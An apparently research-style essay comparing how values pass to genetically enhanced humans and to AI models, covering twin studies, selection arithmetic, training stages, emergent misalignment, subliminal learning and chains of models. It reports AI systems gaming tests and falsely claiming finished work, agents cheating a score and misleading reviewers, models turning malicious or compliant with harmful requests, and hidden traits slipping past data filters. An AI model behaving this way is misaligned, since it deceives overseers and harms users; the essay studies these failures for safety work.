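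If ten independent developers each build an AI system, it is almost impossible for most of the systems to be bad, but the chance that at least one is bad is nearly 10%, compared with 1% for a single system. That is an improvement only if the good systems can contain a bad one. Real developers are also not independent, since they train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire one another's staff. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had acted without authorisation against outside organisations. Similar mistakes in how the companies set up their tests may explain some of this, so the disclosures don't prove that the models share a flaw in their values. If they do share one, the ten systems belong in the same row of the table as the single system, and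 buying from a different company offers no protection.

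## How values pass to enhanced humans

Enhanced children would acquire values as other children do, from inborn drives and emotions, upbringing, culture and their own reflection. Genetic enhancement acts directly only on the inborn part, though selection for intelligence could also change other traits. The other influences would remain, but they might affect an unusual mind differently.

### Where a person's values come from

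Inherited emotions motivate conflicting behaviour. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Hänni emphasises the kinder emotions. He notes that most people would not kill or rob anyone in normal circumstances, and he thinks particular stages of human evolution made us nicer to strangers. Millidge emphasises the drives for power, pleasure and status, and points out that clever people are capable of elaborate betrayals. Both descriptions are accurate, and which drives most influence a person's behaviour depends partly on what happens after birth.

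Parents and teachers pass on values by example, praise and punishment, but children don't simply copy them. Millidge notes that pupils often recognise a lesson as propaganda and conclude the opposite. Children also absorb culture through friends, laws, religion and stories, including ideas that few would work out alone, such as the idea that strangers on other continents have rights.

Reflection can strengthen these values or undo them. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post about people with brain implants, claims that introspection makes people's values more stable, because those who understand their own minds can notice and resist unwanted changes. But according to the post, few people try this and most do it badly, especially when they have just gained power. A commenter on the post adds that kindness alone may not survive much reflection. A kind person might become a utilitarian,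 who wants the greatest total welfare, and conclude that other beings would make better use of the resources that keep existing people alive. The commenter would trust someone more if they had kept promises to their own disadvantage without expecting a reward.

### What twin and adoption studies find

Identical twins share all their DNA, while non-identical twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between non-identical twins, the simplest estimates are

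$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}.$$

Here $h^2$ is the heritability, $c^2$ is the share of variation due to the environment twins share, and $e^2$ is the rest. In a trust game, a player chooses how much money to send a stranger, who may send some back. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives correlations of 0.13 for identical and 0.07 for fraternal American twins. By the formulas, about 12% of the variation is due to genes, 1% to the shared environment and 87% to everything else. The fuller analysis it cites puts heritability at 10% in the American sample and 20% in a Swedish one.

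Estimates from questionnaires are much higher. Several studies cited in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* found that genes account for about half of the differences among adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility. The other half came mainly from experiences that siblings do not share. For antisocial behaviour, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed 41% of the variation to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to other factors.

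The method of measurement explains part of the gap. According to *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, heritability is 60 to 69% when parents report how helpful their seven-year-olds are, but an experimental task with children of about that age showed no significant genetic effect. The task is likely to be the noisier measure, because it covers one occasion and a parent has seen the child on thousands. Random error is counted in $e^2$, so a noisy task makes genes look less important. But parents may also exaggerate how alike their identical twins are, which would inflate the heritability estimate.

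Values in the narrower sense of general goals people consider important show a similar pattern. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all published twin studies of these values and found identical twins more alike than fraternal twins on most of them. The heritability of moral judgements is more disputed. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the first direct test found little genetic influence. Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, later reported strong heritability in two studies with 2,020 participants, using a statistical model of the common factors behind the answers.

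PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports on Australian twins who answered questions about two parts of utilitarian thinking. Concern for everyone's welfare was 58% heritable, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good was 42% heritable. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent. Selecting for concern for everyone's welfare would therefore probably leave willingness to harm about where it is today, but the enhanced people would be far more able to act on it.

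Twin studies can also make cultural inheritance look genetic. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on a trait culturally in the same proportions as genes would, only families separated by adoption or fostering can reveal the difference. Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues (1984) used Danish adoption records to study criminal convictions. Among adopted sons, 13.5% had a conviction when neither their biological nor their adoptive parents had one, 14.7% when only an adoptive parent did, 20% when only a biological parent did, and 24.5% when both a biological and an adoptive parent did. Biological parents mattered even though they had not raised the boys, but most sons of convicted parents of either kind had no conviction.

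All these studies explain differences between people who live in the same society at the same time. If every home in a country teaches that slavery is wrong, that lesson produces no differences and so doesn't affect the estimates, however important it is. In Gallup's polls, American approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. A low figure for the shared environment means only that ordinary homes within one society don't differ in ways that matter much. It doesn't show that enhanced children would turn out the same wherever they grew up.

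### Human brains and human values

Hänni's argument about the values of modified humans, applied to enhanced people, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person's values depend on how that person is built and where they grow up, and small changes in either produce small changes in values.
2. People who grow up in present societies mostly have pretty good values.
3. Enhancement changes people and their societies only somewhat.
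4. Enhanced people will therefore mostly have pretty good values too.

Hänni leaves the third premise implicit by speaking only of "somewhat modified" humans. He adds that people empathize more easily with those who resemble them, and that chains of affection would connect almost everyone. An enhanced girl would have unenhanced parents and probably unenhanced friends and cousins. Even if she were selfish, she would need the same air and food as everyone else, and a law that stopped her from cheating her parents out of their house would protect other people too.

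The third premise is easy to defend if "somewhat" refers to the number of genetic differences, but that number is a poor guide to how far an edited child is from known human beings. Take the earlier example of 10,000 variants and about 300 edits for a gain of 50 IQ points. If both versions of each variant are equally common, two unrelated people differ at about 6,250 of the 10,000 places, while the edited child differs from her unedited self at only about 300. But the differences between unrelated people mostly cancel out, because some raise IQ and others lower it. All 300 edits raise it, so they give the child a combination that hardly anyone has ever had.

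The first premise is true for many changes but not all. Frontotemporal dementia can make a considerate person callous by damaging a limited part of the brain. Some people have little capacity for guilt from childhood, though their brains are clearly human. If selection for intelligence affected the few features on which sympathy depends, similarity in all other features would do little to preserve sympathy.

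Evidence for the second premise comes almost entirely from people who depend on others. Millidge argues that wealth and power tend to corrupt people over time, and enhanced people might gain much of both. They could have values as good as ours and still behave worse, because they would face temptations that most of us never have.

Millidge also disputes that good values are located in the brain at all. In his view, the morals people most want to pass on are mainly cultural and linguistic. They arose because societies need cooperation, and they often conflict with what individuals want for themselves. He points out that values have changed so much that many past societies would regard ours as a disaster, and he sees no reason why the values of enhanced people would stay fixed. Defining whatever they come to believe as correct would be circular, and the same argument would justify any AI's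 values. Hänni would reply that careful reflection differs from mere drift. Millidge thinks nobody can test this, since there is no other history to compare with ours and no neutral standard to judge by.

His argument refutes the view that human biology guarantees good values, since people with much the same brains have both kept slaves and abolished slavery. But it also gives some support to the human route. If culture carries the values that matter, enhanced children in ordinary families would learn them as other children do, and genetic selection would interfere only if it changed how children respond to what they learn.

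A commenter on Hänni's note suggests a way to look for such interference in people alive today. New drives appear at puberty, when a child can already reason well. If high intelligence makes people develop strange goals from ordinary drives, the values of very bright teenagers should change more at puberty than those of their classmates. The commenter knew of no study that had tested this.

### How selection for intelligence could change character

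Many genetic variants affect more than one trait. The genetic correlation between two traits measures how far the genetic influences on one go together with those on the other, from −1 to 1. If selection raises the first trait by $\Delta X$ standard deviations, the expected change in the second is

$$\Delta Y = \Delta X \times r_g \times \sqrt{\frac{h_Y^2}{h_X^2}},$$

where $r_g$ is the genetic correlation and $h_X^2$ and $h_Y^2$ are the heritabilities.

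Suppose that IQ rises by 3.3 SD, the gain in TsviBT's estimate. Assume a heritability of 0.7 for IQ and 0.5 for some harmful trait, such as callousness, and a genetic correlation of 0.2 between them. These three figures are invented for the example. The harmful trait then rises by

$$3.3 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.7}} \approx 0.56 \text{ SD}.$$

A shift of 0.56 SD is not large. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates found a bigger difference, about 0.75 SD, between the youngest and oldest adults in how much weight they give to values such as loyalty, authority and purity, and young and old still manage to live together. The danger comes from people at the extreme. If one person in a hundred is callous enough to be dangerous today, the threshold is 2.33 SD above the mean for callousness. Shifting the whole bell curve up by 0.56 SD puts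 that threshold only 1.77 SD above the new mean, so about 3.8% of enhanced people pass it.

| Assumed genetic correlation | Shift in the harmful trait | Share above today's one-in-a-hundred threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.56 SD | 0.2% |
| 0 | none | 1% |
| 0.1 | +0.28 SD | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | +0.56 SD | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | +1.39 SD | 18% |

Rarer extremes would increase by a larger factor. With a correlation of 0.2, a degree of callousness now found in one person in 10,000 would become about eight times as common. If programmes raised IQ by 7 SD, nearly 13% would be above the one-in-a-hundred threshold. These results assume that the bell curve keeps its shape and that the genetic correlation stays the same under strong selection, which nobody has checked in people.

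If the genetics of both traits were fully known, selecting against the harmful trait at the same time would solve the problem while giving up little of the gain in intelligence. With a correlation of 0.2 between the traits, the same strength of selection could hold callousness at its present average and still achieve 98% of that gain, a loss of about one IQ point out of 50.

Even a poor polygenic score for callousness would help. Suppose it captured a fifth of the relevant genetic variance and the overlap with intelligence were spread evenly over the variants. Holding this score constant would leave four fifths of the shift, or 0.45 SD. Pushing the score about 1.4 SD below average would cancel the rest. That is a small change for methods that could in theory move a score by 10 SD. But researchers would need a good estimate of the total shift, including the part the score doesn't capture,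 to know how far to push.

Parents could not select for a trait that no one had measured. Large genetic studies rely on tests, medical records and questionnaires. These don't measure how someone would treat a defenceless population after gaining control of a government, because few participants have been in that position. Some measured traits may also affect values in ways that parents would not expect. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* that a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, was associated with a person's whole pattern of values. Parents who chose less anxious children for the children's own sake would also be choosing children with somewhat different priorities.

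Errors in the genetic data can also give enhanced people worse character. The commenter who accepted a 1% rate of psychopaths among enhanced people did not expect 10% unless many participants in the genetic studies had cheated on tests or misreported their results. If cheating raised people's scores, variants that make people more willing to cheat would look like variants for intelligence.

Breeding from the most productive hens may favour aggressive birds, because a hen can lay more eggs than her cage-mates partly by bullying them. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, William Muir (1996) instead kept or rejected whole families according to how they did when they shared a cage. Annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Human success at school or in business can also come partly at other people's expense, so a score based on income might favour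 ruthlessness more than one based on a reasoning test would.

### Intelligence and character today

Existing data give little sign that the genetic correlation in the example is as high as 0.2. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) compared the genetics of intelligence in 269,867 people with the genetics of other traits. They found correlations of roughly −0.2 with schizophrenia and between −0.3 and −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so selection for intelligence should make both conditions rarer. The correlation with autism was positive, at about 0.2, which suggests that selection for intelligence could alter how people relate to one another, though autism isn't a defect of character.

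Personality is only weakly linked to intelligence. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined data on more than 160,000 people and found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.20 with openness to new ideas, −0.09 with neuroticism and almost none with agreeableness. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) examined 48 samples and found no consistent link between mental ability and narcissism, psychopathy or manipulativeness. These findings are mildly reassuring about modest enhancement. But most participants in such studies are within two standard deviations (SD) of average intelligence, so the findings are weak evidence about a group whose typical member is 3.3 SD above average.

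Experiments with repeated games measure the behaviour of able people, not just what they say about themselves. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) sorted university students by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Defecting on a cooperative partner gained a player 2 units at once but risked losing 23 in each later round, of which there were three on average.

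Both groups started by cooperating at similar rates. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring one. When asked why they cooperated, the groups gave similar weight to its being right or feeling nice. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which Proto and colleagues interpret as losing sight of a long-term plan. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was generally low in both groups.

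The students with higher scores were therefore better at cooperating when it was profitable, which is different from caring more about their partners. Their skill is still useful to other people. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, the two groups' earnings converged over time, so the high scorers do not seem to have exploited the others.

That changed when players knew who was cleverer. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. When players learned that theirs was higher, their odds of opening with cooperation fell by more than 75%. A 75% fall in the odds would take a cooperation rate of 60% down to 27%. The working paper attributes the fall to players trying to earn more, while the version published in 2024 attributes it to lower trust in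 the partner.

In a second game, the players earned nothing unless they settled on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. The higher scorers tried to force their own preferred outcome when the gap in payoffs was small, but gave way more often when it was large.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the higher scorers eventually learned that defecting left them worse off and went back to cooperating. They learned this because their partners could hurt them by defecting in return. Enhanced people might not learn the same from a population that had little to offer them and no way to retaliate. The players were all ordinary volunteers, mostly students, and were much closer in ability than an enhanced adult and an average one would be.

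Follow-ups of exceptionally able children cover abilities closer to those expected of enhanced humans. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before the age of 13. That corresponds to an IQ of about 156, slightly above that of the typical child in TsviBT's calculation. Of these people, 44% had doctorates by age 38, and many held senior posts. The study recorded their careers and achievements, but almost nothing about whether they were honest or kind.

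Miraca Gross (2006) followed 60 Australians with IQs of 160 or more for two decades. Those who had skipped several school years mostly reported good friendships and satisfying lives. Many of those who had stayed with children their own age had serious difficulty getting on with other people. The groups were small, and the children who skipped years may already have been easier to get on with. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea of raising enhanced children among ordinary classmates. They may need older classmates, or each other, to learn to live with people.

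The children in these studies scored well below the 7 SD that TsviBT hopes for. They also reached their scores through natural variation, which combines genetic variants in many different ways, whereas a selection programme might use the same variants repeatedly.

Intelligence does not seem to make people reflect more honestly. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers to interpret. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same kind of table was about a gun ban, they divided along party lines more than other people did. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no such link between numerical ability and political bias in a large representative sample, so the gun-ban result may be wrong. But Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie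 Toplak (2013) concluded that the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence. Enhanced people could therefore judge their own conduct with as much bias as anyone else and be better at defending it.

### Who chooses the traits

In a free market, parents would make most of the choices, and their goals would differ. A commenter on Hänni's note expects some to select only against disease, others to add a little intelligence and a few to add as much as they can. In a survey by Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023), 38% of Americans said they would probably screen their embryos if it improved the child's chance of getting into a top university. These differences would make enhanced people less likely to share the same fault.

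Parents choose for their own child, and some traits help one child while harming other children. If competitive children do slightly better at school, each couple has a reason to want a child who is a little more competitive than the others. If every couple acted on this, no child would gain an advantage, and all of them would live in a harsher world. Parents also have less reason to select for generosity, because it mainly benefits other people's children. Governments could change these incentives, for instance by paying for screening only when parents also select against traits linked to cruelty.

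Somebody would then have to decide which traits count as cruel or antisocial, and governments have a bad record of making such decisions. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials had labelled them feeble-minded. A government with modern tools could select for character on a larger scale. If it had a score for loyalty to authority that correlated at only 0.1 with the real trait, ten SD of selection on that score would still raise loyalty by one SD. The average child in the programme would then be more loyal than 84% of people today.

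A central programme would also bring back the danger of a shared fault. One remedy is to vary the edits, which the commenter who was relaxed about a few psychopaths suggests in a thought experiment about handing the future to ten enhanced clones of themselves. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, so a programme could do this on a larger scale too, though each child would miss some of the strongest variants. A government that wanted loyal citizens would have no reason to accept that loss.

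## How values pass into machines and from model to model

Developers give current AI systems their dispositions in stages. A language model first learns to predict human text, then to imitate examples of a good assistant, and finally to behave in ways that earn a reward. The model copies a great deal from people in the early stages, but by the end people mostly choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

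### From human text to rewarded behaviour

In pretraining, a program works through trillions of words from books, websites and computer code, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token better. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to it. To predict what people will write next, a model has to pick up a lot about how they argue, comfort, bargain and lie. The formula gives a nurse's letters no more weight than a swindler's. Pretraining therefore copies human values in all their variety, vices included, and produces a model that can continue almost any character's words but has no settled character of its own.

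*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training text about AI can be self-fulfilling, so that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines is more likely to act like one. If so, developers could improve a model by adding better examples. One text in the paper outlines a film about Lumen, an AI that looks after a line of successors and finds that even a modest drift in values can, over generations, lead to outcomes nobody intended.

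Developers next train the model on demonstrations, which are conversations where a person or another model has written the answer a good assistant would give. The model is still imitating text, but now the text of one chosen character. Companies also describe that character in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the new versions. The principles come from very few people, and the rewritten answers depend on how a model interprets them.

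This training can change a model's measured values a lot or hardly at all. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models before and after it, using the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, as a human baseline. In two small Llama 3.2 models, the value profile's direction shifted by 83 and 89 degrees, almost a right angle. In the earlier Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, it shifted by less than 7 degrees. So a model's stated values may come much more from its developer's choices than from the human record, though the balance differs between models.

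The next stage is preference training, in which raters compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model also learns from people at this stage, but it learns which answers they approve of, and they approve of flattering answers as well as honest ones.

In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model attempts a programming or mathematics problem many times, an automatic check grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. People choose the problem and usually write the check, but they do not show the model how to pass it or give the model a reason to care about the result. This training can make the model persistent and thorough, but it can also give it a habit of exploiting flaws in the check.

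### Whether the result is human values

There is a good case that this process transmits values fairly well. If Millidge is right that culture and language carry the morals that matter, a system that learns from language has access to most of what it needs. Today's models already apply ordinary moral ideas competently to new cases. Developers can also specify a character, see how it turns out and revise it, whereas parents can't choose everything a child reads or start the same child again with better instructions. Because pretraining has already taught the model what honest and kind people are like, a developer only has to select a character the model knows.

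The argument against relying on rewards to instil values is that rewards depend on behaviour, and many motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions. On 980 of them the graders can tell a true answer from a false one, and on the other 20 they prefer a pleasing but false answer. A model that wants to be honest earns 980 points. A model that wants approval gives the same answers to the 980 questions, tells the graders what they like on the other 20, and earns 1,000. Training on these rewards therefore slightly favours the wrong motive. The difference hardly matters until the model moves on to work that its graders mostly can't check. Greater capability has a similar effect, because a model gains from wanting to fool its graders only if it is able to.

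Developers' own assessments show the two motives diverging. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results on impossible programming tasks, where an honest model has to admit failure. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models could no doubt explain why cheating is wrong. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra may behave better, though the doubts about monitoring described earlier also apply to that result.

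Each case is partly right. Pretraining gives a model an understanding of human values, and later training determines how far that understanding guides its behaviour. Children also learn from praise and punishment, which act only on behaviour, but their inherited emotions make some motives far more likely than others. A language model has no inherited emotions, but the characters it learned from human text may have a similar effect if the one its developers chose is stable enough.

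### Narrow training with broad effects

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) casts doubt on that stability. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. Afterwards, when the model was used for conversations unrelated to programming, its answers included malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

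Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that a user had requested for a computer security class. The difference apparently lay in the character that the answers implied. Someone who quietly plants flaws in a trusting person's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model seems to have learned to be that sort of character.

Other researchers have repeated the result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four model families it tested on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the experiment to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously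 wrong ones. Subtle errors are also the kind developers are most likely to leave in training data by accident.

The effect is broad but uneven. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sports each answered 168 questions from outside their field eight times. They gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases respectively, so most of their answers were still acceptable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be. Which questions get misaligned answers therefore depends partly on what the model had learned earlier.

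Retraining a misaligned model can leave some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the standard test, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When the test included instructions that set up a programming context like the one in the insecure-code training, the model was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions.

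These results show that a few thousand bad examples can undo a character that took far more work to build. But they are fairly encouraging about training on examples as a way to pass on values. A model that generalises from planting security holes to general malice has evidently learned that human vices tend to go together, and it has presumably learned the same about virtues. Training on good examples might then have effects as broad as training on bad ones.

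### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can remove bad examples only if they can recognise them. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any output that contained something other than numbers in the right format, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and 60% of the time afterwards.

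Models can pass on misalignment in the same way. Student models trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered solutions to mathematics problems gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\delta$, so that its parameters are $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on the training data for a small change in its parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by about

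$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0 .$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher along the direction of the trait, whatever the data are about. This argument assumes that the two models share a starting point, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers see the effect most consistently when both derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher generated the data eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding the direction to an ordinary model was enough to produce it.

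The effect may be less robust than the calculation suggests. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small add-on. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case the student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same instructions as training and 12.9% of the time when it used none, against a baseline of 8.9%. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not say how that service updates a model, so it is too early to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one method.

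If it does hold for large models, a developer who trains a new model on an old one's outputs cannot rely on reading those outputs to detect bad values. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained this way can also pick up related traits, so testing it for the old model's known faults may not be enough either.

### Fidelity along a chain of models

Developers increasingly use one model to write the demonstrations, grade the answers or design the tests for the next. Suppose each model passes on 99% of the values it received, the losses at different steps are independent, and nobody corrects them. After 20 steps, the share that remains is

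$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 .$$

If each model passes on its values to the next with 95% fidelity, 36% of the original values would remain after 20 steps. With 99.9% fidelity, 98% would remain. If a new model arrives every four months, 20 steps take less than seven years, compared with five or six centuries for 20 human generations.

Keeping 99% at each step leaves about 82% after twenty steps, and how bad that is depends on what the 99% measures. If each model holds all the original values slightly less firmly than the one before, the twentieth might still be decent. If each step has a 1% chance of losing something essential, such as concern for people who have no power, about 18% of chains end with a model that lacks it. The losses may also overlap. If the same 1% of values is at risk at every step, the total loss stays near 1%, because those values can be lost only once.

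Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this calculation in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and used these to train a fresh copy of the original model. Each copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Across three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers for how much of their output would get through the filter, so the chains are not a random sample.

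The share of the behaviour that each step preserved rose along the chain. The first step, from text about owls to bare numbers, kept 56% of it, and later steps kept an average of 86% and then 93% of what was left. The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed the instructions that had opened every training conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with loving owls. Adding that difference to an untrained copy made it mention owls in 19% of its answers, even without the instructions.

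A liking for owls is harmless, but a bad trait might persist in the same way. Passing traits on faithfully therefore helps only if the first model is good.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits can also grow from one model to the next. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and hostility to humans, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every new model started from the original one, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents produced a clear increase, and stronger traits usually came with less coherent writing. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when the researchers instead kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's.

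Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang describe a more alarming case in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026). They trained a model to give, without a hint, the answers it would give with one, then used the updated model to produce the answers for the next round. The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the model refused at first, and the hint was just the word "Excellent". Over successive rounds, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests it had never trained on. On a test of 440 such requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in one 14-billion-parameter model and from 31% to 97% in another. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 64%.

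These figures come from the point in training where harmful behaviour was greatest. Specially selected harmless requests caused the problem, but randomly generated ones did not. The increase grew with model size, up to the 32 billion parameters that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. They tentatively suggest that the hint slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the change. In this experiment, as in the one where traits grew reliably, the researchers kept updating the same model. Starting each model afresh from a common original seems to offer real protection, which developers give up if they let a system learn continuously from its own work.

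### What correction between steps can do

In practice, successive models from a company do not depend only on one another. A newly pretrained model starts again from human text, and the developer applies the written principles again. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, gives a formula for chains with such an outside supply. In a world that does not change, the share $q$ of the original knowledge that a chain holds follows

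$$q_{t+1} = \varphi + (1 - \varphi)\,\sigma\, q_t ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the share that fresh human data supply at each step and $\sigma$ is the fidelity of copying. Without fresh data, $q$ falls towards zero. With any steady supply it levels off, at $\varphi / (1 - (1-\varphi)\sigma)$.

Le tested how well knowledge survives this kind of chain, using a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations in which each model trained only on its predecessors' output, 20% of the rarer words remained in the training text. With 10% fresh text in each generation, 49% remained, and with half fresh text, 86% remained. Rare words disappeared first. If values are lost in the same way, those that few people write about, such as the concerns of small communities, would disappear first.

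Here $\varphi$ is the share of missing values that a developer restores at each step. With 99% fidelity and a tenth of the missing values restored each time, the chain levels off at about 92% of the original values. The result depends heavily on the standard the developer checks against. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can repair new losses but accepts all the older ones as normal.

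| Share of the detected loss restored at each step | Values left after 20 steps, checking against the previous model | Values left after 20 steps, checking against the original standard |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 83% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | almost 100% |

AI systems can already do some of this correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model and rejected methods that harmed general ability.

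For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which human experts had proposed methods, the agents outscored the best human method after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 experts had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs were partial. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

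One part of the study comes close to a real case of one model passing values to another. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The small number of examples supports the idea that the effects of good examples can spread widely, at least for faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

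Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but some agents disguised training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

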